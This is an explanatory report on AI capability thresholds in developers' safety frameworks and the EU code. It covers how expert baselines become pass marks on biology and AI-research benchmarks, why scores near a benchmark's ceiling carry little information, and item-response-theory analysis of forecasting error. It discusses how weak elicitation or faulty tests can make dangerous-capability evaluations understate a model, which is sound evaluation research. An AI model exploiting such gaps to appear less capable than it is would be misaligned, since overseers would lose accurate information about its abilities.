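# Capability thresholds near the top of a benchmark's range and the forecasting problem they create

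## What is a capability threshold, and how does it become a score on a test?

A capability threshold is a written description of a level of dangerous ability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or doing AI research without human help, at which an AI developer has promised to apply stronger safeguards. Thresholds appear in safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company will look for such abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, and the frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

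Nobody knows which future model will be the first that could do serious damage, and the heaviest precautions are expensive, so a threshold lets a developer postpone them until a model warrants them. A threshold also has to refer to a particular actor. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, describes it as a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Actors already have some money, training and equipment, and an AI model may add to what they can do. A model that makes the harm feasible for a state laboratory may still leave an amateur far from being able to cause it.

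Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on testing released with the model that February, includes two examples of capability thresholds. A model reaches AI R&D-4 when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. It reaches CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) when it can "substantially uplift moderately-resourced state programs", where uplift means help beyond what people could manage without the model. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had crossed neither threshold, though it found both harder to rule out than it would have liked.

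The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* behind that release set requirements for each threshold, under the heading "Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards". A model that crossed AI R&D-4 needed a security standard that Anthropic already had in place, plus a written case identifying the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. At the next threshold, AI R&D-5, a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. The policy required at least enough security to stop a hostile state from stealing such a model, and the company had not yet worked out the remaining commitments. Anthropic has since reorganised the document. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July, is mostly devoted to a safety roadmap and a series of risk reports.

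### From a sentence to a number

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability, which can't itself be run as a test. Testing CBRN-4 directly would take a state weapons programme, and testing AI R&D-4 directly would mean giving a model a junior researcher's job for some months and seeing whether anyone had to step in. Developers instead pick a proxy task that resembles part of the dangerous activity, measure how well human specialists do on it (the expert baseline), and choose a pass mark, the score they will take as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. The pass mark is often the expert baseline itself. Anthropic uses "threshold" both for the ability described in its policy and for the score on an individual test, which makes its reports easy to misread. Here the score is always called the pass mark.

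A virology test shows how a threshold becomes a score. The threshold is lower than CBRN-4 and concerns a model's ability to help people with only basic technical training make and use CBRN weapons. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio wrote questions that combine text with images, and in the hardest version the model must select every correct answer and no wrong one. SecureBio also gave the questions to human experts, who averaged 22.1%. Anthropic then took that average as its pass mark, which a model reaches if it equals or beats the average after a serious attempt to get its best performance.

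Each step in this chain can fail. A questionnaire about weapons doesn't test laboratory work, and Anthropic says it is unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge. CSIS describes two studies suggesting that a model's help with written protocols may not carry over to lab work, at least with the models tested. In one, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants worked in a wet lab with help from mid-2025 models, and the researchers found no significant effect on completing the multi-stage work.

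Choosing a pass mark also requires judgement. For one machine-learning task, speeding up a piece of low-level code, Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about an hour to achieve a fourfold speed-up and about forty hours to achieve a 300-fold one. Anthropic also built a suite (a fixed set of tasks combined into a single score) from scaled-down versions of its own past research projects. It weighted the tasks by quality and by how well they covered the skills it cares about, then picked a cautious pass mark, conceding that the line between weak and strong performance is subjective. For a set of "creative biology" questions, the company could not say what the pass mark should be, and it declined to treat the results as strong evidence either way.

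Anthropic has also changed a threshold after setting it. In one trial, PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help. Anthropic had registered that an average below 4.5 critical failures out of 18 would be an important warning sign. After further analysis and talks with experts, it lowered the figure to 1.8, which makes the warning harder to trigger. The change did not affect the verdict on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, above both figures, but a reader who sees only "did not cross" would not know that the threshold had changed.

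### Ruling out and ruling in

Most of these tests are meant to show that a model is not dangerous. Anthropic calls them rule-out evaluations, and if a model scores below the pass mark, the company concludes that it lacks the capability. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has the capability, and its pass mark is higher. Some suites have both. On a set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% rules out the lower biological threshold, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and anything between calls for more testing. Even a score above 80% isn't decisive by itself, because the chief executive and a designated officer decide based on all the evidence.

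When a model exceeds a rule-out mark, the test can therefore no longer prove that the model is safe, but this does not prove that it is dangerous. Anthropic reasons that a model unable to do most of the small research tasks in its test could not be an adequate junior researcher, since junior researchers do such tasks routinely. But a model can do every task on the list and still lose track of a project in its second week, so doing the tasks is necessary for the job and far from sufficient.

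Some invented numbers make the asymmetry plain. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous capability, which is odds of 1 to 4. A model that has it would score below the pass mark only 2 times in 100, and a model without it 60 times in 100. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two chances:

- After a low score the multiplier is 0.02/0.60, or 1/30, and the probability drops from 20% to under 1%.
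- After a high score the multiplier is 0.98/0.40, or 2.45, and the probability rises from 20% to about 38%.

The low score nearly closes the question, while the high score leaves the evaluator with worse news and more work to do.

This calculation assumes that a capable model scores low only 2 times in 100, and some researchers doubt that anyone can justify that figure. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argued that evaluations give only a lower bound on ability. A model that succeeds at a task can do it, but when a model fails, the testers may not have known how to draw the ability out. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the flaws in a benchmark covering one class of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better tools and procedures, known as scaffolding, and it exploited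 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. If poor testing makes a capable model score low 30 times in 100 in the invented case above, a low score cuts the probability that the model is capable only from 20% to about 11%, which is too high to rule the capability out.

Developers try to compensate for this. Anthropic tests versions of the model without safety training, so that refusals do not lower the score, gives the model many attempts, and often reports the best result from any version. These steps narrow the gap but do not close it. On the code speed-up task, Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard tools and 427-fold with an experimental set, and a company that had never built the second set could not have noticed the difference. Barnett and Thiergart say that to assess misuse, testers need only be better than the likely misusers at drawing ability out of a model, which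 is feasible in principle but not achieved in practice. To assess a model acting on its own, they say, testers would have to match what the model could draw out of itself. A low score on a well-run test is much better evidence than a high one, but its value depends on the quality of the testing, which pass marks don't measure.

### Two things that developers call "saturated"

Every suite has a ceiling, which is the highest score it allows, and a dynamic range, which is the span of ability over which improvement visibly changes the score. A spelling test for ten-year-olds has a ceiling of 100%, and its dynamic range covers roughly the abilities of ten-year-olds. Professional editors would all score close to 100%, so nobody could use the test to rank them.

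Developers call a benchmark "saturated", in the strict sense, when scores bunch up near its maximum. Cybench, for example, is a public collection of 40 hacking puzzles taken from competitions. On the 37 that Anthropic ran, its successive models solved 60%, 79% and then 93% on a single attempt. With thirty attempts, Opus 4.6 solved all of them. Anthropic said that the test was saturated and that it could no longer use its existing cyber benchmarks to track progress.

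But Anthropic uses the same word for something else. On the suite of scaled-down research projects, Opus 4.6 scored 0.61 against a pass mark of 0.60. Nearly two-fifths of the scale was still empty, and a better model could easily have scored higher. Anthropic nevertheless counted its task-based AI research tests as saturated, because a score above the mark can no longer show that the capability is absent. A better name for this is loss of rule-out value, and it can happen at any height. It can even happen where there is no ceiling, as on the code speed-up task, where the result is a multiple with no fixed top and Opus 4.6 went past the mark of 100-fold anyway. (One use of the word fits neither sense. The company also listed CyberGym, another hacking benchmark, as saturated at 66%, although its policy set no formal cyber threshold for the model to have crossed.)

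A suite that has lost only its rule-out value still ranks models, so a developer can see how far past the pass mark each new release has gone. A saturated suite no longer shows this. The bad case is when a suite loses its rule-out value and saturates at almost the same time, because the experts whose scores set the pass mark were themselves near the ceiling. The developer then gets little sense of how far a model is from the mark as it approaches, or how far beyond it the next model has gone.

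### Why anyone needs a date

Someone has to estimate when a model will cross a capability threshold, because work on some safeguards has to start before then. Security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service takes months or years to build, and a convincing written case that a model is not pursuing goals of its own probably does too. If a developer waited for tests on a finished model to show that it had crossed the threshold, these protections would not be ready in time.

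Frameworks have usually relied on what Barnett and Thiergart call a safety buffer. Testers look for a weaker, earlier ability, and the gap between that and the dangerous one is meant to give the developer time to prepare. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that the gap is dependable, because it may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one improvement may produce both abilities at once. Developers' warnings also tend to be vague. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic expected "with high probability" that models in the near future could cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, but gave no date.

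Companies that sign the EU's code for advanced AI models have agreed, on paper, to do better than that. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (July 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter applies only to the makers of the most advanced models. Its chairs assumed it would cover some 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

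The code's term for a threshold is "systemic risk tier". Under Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's text, signatories define tiers in terms of what a model can do, make them measurable, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires a company's framework to estimate when the company reasonably foresees having a model that goes beyond "the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by any of its current ones. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys, aggregated forecasts, or work done jointly with other companies. The company has to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties. Signatories also promise their best efforts to gather information for these estimates after a model is on the market, and to review the framework at least once a year. METR (2025),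 a research organisation that tests AI models, released a template framework based largely on the chapter, with a section for "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

The wording doesn't limit how wide the range may be, so a company could in principle answer with a span of several years if it gave its reasons. It also doesn't prescribe a method, although the reports that companies file on each model must show how test scores compare with human baselines where these exist.

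The estimate does affect other parts of the chapter. When a company judges whether a model's risks are acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for improvements after the test date, the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Under Measure 4.2, if it is reasonably foreseeable that the risk will soon become unacceptable, the company must act before going any further by adding safeguards, reassessing the risk and, where necessary, restricting or withholding the model.

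## Where on the scale do expert pass marks actually sit?

On several biology tests that developers use, a pass mark set at expert level is far below the highest possible score, contrary to what the worry about full suites assumes. Expert virologists average 22.1% on the best known of these tests, and two similar question sets have expert baselines of about a third. Some pass marks are at 80% or 90% of the scale, but test designers picked most of those numbers without basing them on scores that a group of experts achieved.

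### The marks in one system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives both a pass mark and a score for most of its tests in biology and AI research. The table sorts some of these tests by where the pass mark lies on the scale.

| Suite | Mark | What the mark stands for | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low on a bounded scale** | | | |
| Creative biology questions | 14% | Average of biology PhDs on some of the questions; a baseline, not an adopted pass mark | 60.3% |
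| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1% | Average of expert virologists | 48.3% |
| **Near the middle** | | | |
| SWE-bench Verified, hard subset | 50% (22.5 of 45) | A majority of software tasks that take over an hour | 47.2% (21.24 of 45) |
| Long-form virology, rule-out | 50% | Chosen cut-off | 79% and 90% on two tasks |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.60 | Cautious cut-off for an entry-level researcher | 0.61 |
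| **Near the top** | | | |
| Long-form virology, rule-in | 80% | Chosen cut-off | 79% and 90% on two tasks |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.9 | About 8 hours of expert work | 0.975 (best run) |
| Novel compiler, complex tests | 90% | About 40 hours of expert work | 65.8% |
| **No ceiling** | | | |
| Small-model training | 4 times faster | An expert's reference solution, 4 to 8 hours of work | 34 times |
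| Kernel speed-up | 100 times faster | Between 1 hour of expert work (4 times) and 8 hours (200 times) | 427 times (best run, experimental tools) |

Only the two lowest figures in the table come from giving a group of specialists the same kind of questions as the model. The highest marks on bounded scales are cut-offs, and for two of these Anthropic estimated how long an expert would need to reach the mark. If "expert-level" means what experts scored, it is a low number in this set of tests.

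The height of a mark also tells a reader little about whether the model has passed it. Opus 4.6 went past both of the low figures and past the 0.9 on the reinforcement-learning task, in which the model has to build tools that make a weaker model better at a text-based game. It fell well short of 90% on the complex compiler tests, although it passed 98.2% of the basic ones. (Anthropic's summary of this group of tests names only time-series forecasting as an exception to the general success, but the compiler result is an exception too.)

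### What happens when specialists sit the test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the SecureBio test from the previous section. It covers practical laboratory troubleshooting, and SecureBio wrote the questions so that a web search would not answer them. The experts who scored 22.1% had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-areas of virology, so the choice of experts doesn't explain the low baseline.

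The all-or-nothing scoring rule explains much of why expert scores look so low. Suppose a question has five statements, and an expert has a 74% chance of judging each one correctly, independently of the others. The expert's chance of getting all five right is 0.74^5, or about 22%. On the same assumptions, a model that scores 48.3% judges about 86.5% of the statements correctly.

These figures are only illustrative, because real judgements about one experiment aren't independent and the number of statements varies. But they show that where a pass mark falls depends on how the test is marked as well as on how good experts are. If each statement were marked separately, the same experts would score about 74%, roughly halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and 100%.

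Two other question sets have the same format and similar baselines. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared biology novices who had internet access, with or without several AI models, to experts and to models working alone. Experts averaged 31.0% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and 32.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test. Working alone, the models, all from 2025, averaged 41.1% on the pathogen test, and one reached 49.2% on the molecular biology test. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues, so their scores would presumably have been higher with more time or consultation.

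An average also doesn't show how widely experts' scores vary. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading model in the original VCT study outscored 94% of the expert virologists. By 2026, SecureBio had tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports in that model's system card that it exceeded all expert human scores on SecureBio's fixed question sets. A developer could set the pass mark at the score of the average, median or best expert, and each choice would give a different threshold and crossing date.

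VCT therefore stopped being useful for rule-out when the model's score was only about halfway up the scale, far from the ceiling.

### LAB-Bench and WMDP

*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, reviewed the biological risk tests that eight AI companies had reported. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The public sets that appeared most often were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP.

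LAB-Bench (Language Agent Biology Benchmark) is a set of multiple-choice questions about research work, such as reading figures, handling DNA sequences and finding mistakes in protocols. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) tests hazardous knowledge in textbook style. It was meant to help researchers remove such knowledge from models, which may be why Ho and Berg thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz. They also doubted LAB-Bench's protocol questions, which were made by inserting errors into published protocols, because a real attacker could look up the correct version. They judged VCT substantially more informative than either benchmark.

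By June 2025, in their assessment, LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated and VCT was not. On most public biology question sets, models mostly scored below human experts in early 2023, but by mid-2025 they scored clearly above them and were approaching a perfect score. This is the bad case from the previous section. Whatever the exact expert baselines on these sets, the gap between expert and perfect scores was small enough for models to nearly close it in little more than two years.

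LAB-Bench as a whole is not saturated, though. In the novice study, a model working alone scored only 60.5% on the LAB-Bench questions that the researchers used. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the benchmark's successor, describes near-saturated or superhuman results on some parts, but questions that require looking things up in biological databases remain difficult even for current models. Scores on the questions about planning a cloning experiment have risen past the human level. However, *LABBench2* notes that the original paper attached caveats to its human results on those questions, and the caveats also apply to any pass mark based on those results.

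The same models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on the successor, depending on the model and the type of task, although it tests much the same skills. Its questions mostly ask for an open answer, where the old ones offered a list. A question about a figure may now come with the whole paper, or with no paper at all, in which case the model has to find it first. The old scores near the top therefore reflected the ease of the format as well as the ability of the models.

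### Where the high marks come from

Question writers raise expert baselines when they check their work, because checking removes the questions that experts get wrong. Reviewers of a biology question ask whether the answer is right and whether an expert could reach it from the material given. For one part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues inspected each item by hand to make sure a domain expert could answer it. This is good practice, since a question on which experts disagree may have no correct answer.

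An invented example illustrates the size of the effect. Half the questions in a draft test are easy, and experts answer them correctly 90% of the time. The other half are hard, and experts answer them correctly 30% of the time, so they average 60% on the draft. The editors then keep a question only if two reviewers independently arrive at the author's answer. An easy question survives with probability 0.81 and a hard one with probability 0.09, so nine-tenths of the surviving questions are easy. Experts average 84% on the finished test. The filter has moved the baseline 24 points closer to the ceiling, though the experts know no more biology than before.

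VCT avoided this because SecureBio wanted to test knowledge that is hard to find and mostly learned by practice. A test designed to be hard for experts leaves room to score above them, but it is also harder to be sure that its official answers are right.

Multi-step work gives designers another reason to set high pass marks. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. OpenAI makes a similar argument for one of its protein-binding tests, saying that errors compound across the steps of a biological experiment, so a real change in capability is most likely once the success rate at each step is fairly high. It therefore proposed 50% correct as the level of concern, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

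On a test of designing DNA sequences, OpenAI set the mark at winning 80% of comparisons against a freely available design program. Parity would be 50%, so the mark requires clear superiority. Neither 80% nor 50% is an expert baseline. GPT-5.5 won 13.8%, and the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro won 16.5%. Although the mark is high on the scale, it causes no difficulty for now because the scores OpenAI has to interpret are far below it.

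Compounding errors are a reason to set a high mark, but not to choose 80% over 75% or 87%. Anthropic's account of its long-form virology tasks doesn't tie either the 50% or the 80% mark to an expert score. The 90% mark on the compiler task is also a round number, though a slightly different mark would not have changed the result there, since the score was 65.8%. It would have mattered on the virology task where Opus 4.6 scored 79%, which Anthropic sensibly described as "at" the 80% mark. A slightly lower mark, which could easily have been chosen, would have put that score above it. The two preceding models, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, had scored 89% and 84.5% on the same task, so scores near the mark were falling as the models became more capable in general.

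Some pass marks lie at the top of the scale, and one may lie above it. In one of Anthropic's biological design tests, the lower of two levels of concern requires success on all ten cases. Ho and Berg found the mark that may be out of range in the system card for Claude Opus 4. In a planning trial, Anthropic had defined "significant additional risk" as a fivefold improvement on the 25% that people achieved with the internet alone, which comes to 125%. If the trial was scored out of 100%, no participant could have reached the mark however much the model helped. Anthropic had not stated the range of the scores, so the mark may have been reachable.

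The formula that converts results into scores can also push a pass mark upwards. Anthropic's time-series task asks the model to predict a series of numbers and measures its average squared error, where lower is better. The score is exp(−error/30), so a perfect forecast would earn 1. On the hardest version, the human baseline is an error of 5.3, which converts to 0.838. Opus 4.6 had an error of 5.86, which converts to 0.823. Its error was over 10% larger than the human baseline, but its score was only 0.015 lower. If the series contains any randomness, no forecaster could reach 1.

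### Scales without a top

A speed-up has no maximum, so a test that reports one always has room for a better model. Anthropic says the small-model training task has an "extremely high skill ceiling" because there are many possible improvements, with widely varying speed-ups. A reader can see that a speed-up of 34 times is far past a mark of 4 times.

The reader can't tell how far the model's capability exceeds the pass mark. For the kernel task, the code speed-up from the previous section, Anthropic estimates that an expert would need one hour to reach a speed-up of 4 times, about eight hours to reach 200 times, and forty hours to reach 300 times. The seven hours after the first therefore multiply the speed by fifty, while the next thirty-two multiply it by only one and a half. Opus 4.6's best result of 427 times is beyond the last of these estimates, which don't show whether it corresponds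 to sixty hours of expert work or six hundred.

So an open scale is still limited by the most demanding human work that anyone has estimated. The small-model task has only one such estimate, 4 to 8 hours, and the model's speed-up is more than eight times the speed-up matched to that estimate. In the task of training a simulated four-legged robot, a score of 12 represents about 4 hours of human work, and Opus 4.6's best scores were about 21 and 22. These suites can still rank models, but they no longer show how the models compare with people.

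A developer could extend the comparison by paying experts to spend more time on the task. For the kernel task, each data point would take at least several weeks of skilled labour, and the result would probably depend a good deal on which expert did the work.

### The effective ceiling

On many tests, even a perfect solver would score below 100% because some tasks are faulty. The official answer may be wrong, or a program that checks code may reject a correct solution. If a share *b* of the tasks is faulty in this way, the effective ceiling is 1 − *b* rather than the 100% assumed so far, and a pass mark *m* sits at *m*/(1 − *b*) of the available range. With 10% of the tasks faulty, a mark of 80% is at 89% of the true maximum.

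All-or-nothing questions are more sensitive to errors in the answer key. If each statement in the key has a 2% chance of being wrong, a perfect solver would be marked correct on 90% of five-statement questions and 82% of ten-statement questions. At a 5% error rate, the figures are 77% and 60%. These calculations illustrate how small errors in a key multiply and are not estimates for VCT.

They do make one result harder to interpret. Sonnet 4.5 scored 39.7% on VCT, Opus 4.5 scored 47.7%, and Opus 4.6 scored only 48.3%. The effective ceiling may be closer than it looks, but it is at least as likely that Opus 4.6 was no better at virology than Opus 4.5. Anthropic's trial with PhD-level experts supports the second explanation. Experts using Opus 4.6 wrote protocols with an average score of 0.52, against 0.61 for those using Opus 4.5, although the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day. On the creative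 biology questions, however, Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%, up from 52.4% for Opus 4.5.

A real model can also score above the effective ceiling. If the test was in its training data, it may reproduce the official answer to a faulty question, where a perfect solver would give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Because faulty answer keys lower the scores of models that work out the answers and leaked questions raise the scores of models trained on them, a developer can't tell the size of either effect from the total score alone.

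### The hard subset of SWE-bench Verified

The software engineering row is the strangest in the table. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a report and the relevant code and writes a fix, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. Anthropic uses the 45 problems that people judged to need more than an hour, and sets the pass mark at more than 50%, averaged over ten trials.

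That mark belongs to the lowest of the three autonomy levels Anthropic tracks, a checkpoint for models that can do a wide range of software tasks lasting 2 to 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 problems on average, about the same as Opus 4.5 and just under the 22.5 it needed. Missing the mark had no practical consequence, because Anthropic had already met the checkpoint's requirements. But the result is odd, because Opus 4.6 met most of the marks on the tests for the next level, which Anthropic describes as harder, including some that represent a full day of expert work.

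Anthropic's SWE-bench figure is an average, while many of its other headline figures are best results. This might explain part of the difference, but only a little, because the averages on the kernel, small-model and reinforcement-learning tasks were also above the mark.

Another explanation is that some of the tests are faulty. In February 2026, shortly after Anthropic published the system card, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified. It examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, and it concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

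The link between that audit and Anthropic's 45 problems is an inference. It is a plausible one, because OpenAI examined problems that models often fail and the hard subset is where one would expect to find many of them. If some of the 45 can't be solved as marked, the pass mark is higher than it looks:

| Faulty problems among the 45 | Problems that can be solved | Mark of 22.5 as a share of these | Opus 4.6's 21.24 as a share of these |
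|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 50% | 47% |
| 7 (the rate for the whole set) | 38 | 59% | 56% |
| 15 | 30 | 75% | 71% |
| 20 | 25 | 90% | 85% |

If twenty problems were faulty, a pass mark that appears to be in the middle of the scale would be at 90% of the highest achievable score, and a model stuck just below it could be very good.

However, the audit's higher rate can't fully apply to the 45 problems. If 59.4% of them were impossible, only about 18 would be solvable, and Opus 4.6 solved more than 21. Either the hard subset has a smaller share of faulty problems than OpenAI's sample, or the model sometimes passes a flawed test, by luck or by remembering the original fix. In the second case, the score would be too high on some problems and too low on others.

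The model's weaknesses, rather than faulty tests, may also explain its SWE-bench result. Anthropic's staff reported that Opus 4.6 had trouble keeping track of large codebases and missed the implications of changes that tests did not cover. Fixing a difficult bug in a mature project requires doing both well, whereas the tasks on which the model did so well are mostly self-contained. If this explanation is right, the SWE-bench result is accurate and the model was close to the middle of the scale.

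Someone with the audit's list of faulty problems could check this by removing them from the 45 and scoring the same runs again. If Opus 4.6's success rate rose to 70% or more, the faulty tests would explain most of the puzzle, but if it stayed near 50%, the weakness would be in the model.

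## Why do scores near the top carry so little information?

Even a suite with no faulty tasks measures ability poorly near its ceiling. A very able model and a far abler one both get almost every question right, so their scores may differ by only a point. Educational testers had this problem with pupils long before it arose with AI models. They analyze it with item response theory, in which the probability of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty.

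### The Rasch model

The simplest version of the theory takes its usual name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch and gives each question only one number, its difficulty. Partchev (2004), in *A visual guide to item response theory*, writes the chance *p* of a correct answer as

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. Both lie on the same scale, and only the gap between them matters. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. The unit of the scale is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The chance rises towards 100% without ever reaching it, which means that ability has no upper limit although the score does.

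If the statistical model holds, testers can give different questions to different people and still compare their abilities. Epoch AI uses the same idea in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model a single score estimated from many benchmarks.

A question's information, in this theory, is how much it adds to the precision of an ability estimate. In the Rasch model it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. A small rise in ability raises *p* by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and the luck in a single answer has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Information is the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which leaves *p*(1 − *p*). If someone is certain to answer correctly, luck plays no part, but a little more ability wouldn't change the result either, so the answer adds nothing to the estimate. Information is highest, at 0.25, when success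 and failure are equally likely.

The information in a test is the sum of the information from each question. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the ability estimate, is one divided by the square root of that sum.

### A hundred equal questions

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally difficult questions and the ability of the best models grows by one logit every six months. This rate is invented, but it lets us express errors in logits as months of progress.

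| Ability above the questions' difficulty (logits) | Expected score | Typical error in the score (points) | Standard error of ability (logits) | The same error in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.4 | 0.23 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 88% | 3.2 | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.1 | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.3 | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.8 | 1.23 | 7.4 |

As a model nears the top of a benchmark's range, the error bars around its percentage score shrink, so the results look more exact, while the uncertainty about its ability grows sixfold. Any forecast that starts from such a score includes the larger error.

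Each additional correct answer corresponds to a larger gain in ability near the top of the range. A rise from 50 to 51 correct answers corresponds to 0.04 logits, or about a week of progress at the invented pace, while a rise from 98 to 99 corresponds to 0.70 logits, or about four months. The step from 99 to 100 has no finite size because, as Partchev points out, the best estimate of ability after a perfect score is infinite. In practice, testers assign a conventional finite value instead. Perfect scores are common near the top, since a model whose ability is five logits above the questions' difficulty would get one about half the time.

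A perfect score supports a lower limit on a model's ability. A model at 3.5 logits would answer all 100 questions correctly about one time in twenty, so 3.5 is a reasonable lower limit. The score gives no reason to prefer an estimate of 4 logits to one of 8.

Faulty questions also distort ability estimates more near the ceiling. If two of the 100 questions have wrong answer keys, a model of middling ability scores 49 instead of 50, and its estimated ability drops by 0.04 logits. A model at 5 logits scores about 97 instead of 99, and its estimate drops to 3.6, a loss of more than eight months of progress at the hypothetical pace. A 2% fault rate would be good compared with that of GSM8K, a widely used set of school-level mathematics problems, which *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) puts at about 8.8%. In one case, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

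### Where the questions should be

A question gives the most information about someone who has an even chance of answering it correctly, so a test meant to check for one level of ability should consist of questions at that level. Magnano, Tannoia and Andrà (2013), in *A priori reliability of tests with cut score*, trace this result to the statistician Allan Birnbaum, who worked on pass-fail tests in the 1960s. Birnbaum assumed two levels of ability, one definitely too low and one definitely high enough, and showed that a test makes the fewest wrong decisions when the difficulty of every question lies between them. As the two levels come together, the best test has only questions whose difficulty equals the threshold. The pass mark on such a test would be about 50%.

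A benchmark with a higher pass mark needs more questions for the same precision at that mark. Each question carries 0.25 units of information at a score of 50%, but only 0.09 at 90%. A standard error of 0.20 logits at the pass mark therefore requires 100 questions if the mark is 50%, about 280 if it is 90%, and over 2,500 if it is 99%.

Examiners plan tests for precision near the pass mark. A patent describes a method that Lord proposed in 1980 and the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, put into use. The designer first decides how wide the confidence interval for ability may be near the pass mark, then makes the test long enough to achieve that. Anthropic explains its choice of thresholds by what a given score would mean in expert work, but doesn't discuss how precise the measurement is at those thresholds.

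A pass mark near the top of a benchmark's range leads to more wrong verdicts. Suppose two suites test for the same capability threshold, each with 100 questions of equal difficulty. A model exactly at the threshold would average 50% on the harder suite and 90% on the easier one, and each suite uses that average as its pass mark. A model half a logit below the threshold would reach the mark by luck less than 1% of the time on the harder suite and about 8% of the time on the easier one. The opposite error is worse for safety, and a model half a logit above the threshold would miss the mark less than 1% of the time on the harder suite and about 5% of the time on the easier one.

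Very low marks, such as the expert average of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, cause less trouble than very high ones because models improve over time. A mark at 22% needs about 1.5 times as many questions as a mark at 50%, the same as a mark at 78%. But a model that has passed 22% moves towards the middle of the scale, where the suite measures best. Claude Opus 4.6's 48.3% was close to the most informative score the test could give. After a model passes 90%, each improvement makes the next measurement worse.

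Because scores come in whole numbers, a short test can misclassify test-takers near a threshold even when it measures ability there almost as precisely as its length allows. Magnano and colleagues simulated a ten-question test with a threshold at −0.20 logits, where its standard error was 0.65, compared with 0.63 for an ideal ten-question test. Five correct answers corresponded to an ability of −0.23, slightly below the threshold, so the pass mark had to be six, which corresponded to 0.20. As a result, 59% of simulated test-takers with an ability of −0.17, who should just have passed, failed. Some safety suites are about this short, such as Anthropic's biological design test, which has ten cases.

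### Mixing easy and hard questions

Real suites contain questions of varying difficulty, which reduces the loss of information near the top. If the 100 equally difficult questions are replaced with five groups of 20, at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 logits, a model with an ability of 5 scores about 94% instead of 99%, and the standard error falls from 1.23 to 0.45 logits. In the middle of the range, the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.32. For the same precision, a pass mark at 90% now needs only 1.5 times as many questions as one at 50%.

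That last figure makes the mixed suite look better than it is, because the ratio falls mainly as a result of less precise measurement in the middle of the range. At a score of 90%, the standard error is 0.39 logits for the mixed suite and 0.33 for the suite of equal questions, and no mixture can have a smaller standard error than equal questions at the same score. The mixture does move the ceiling further up the ability scale, so a model has to be better to reach 90%.

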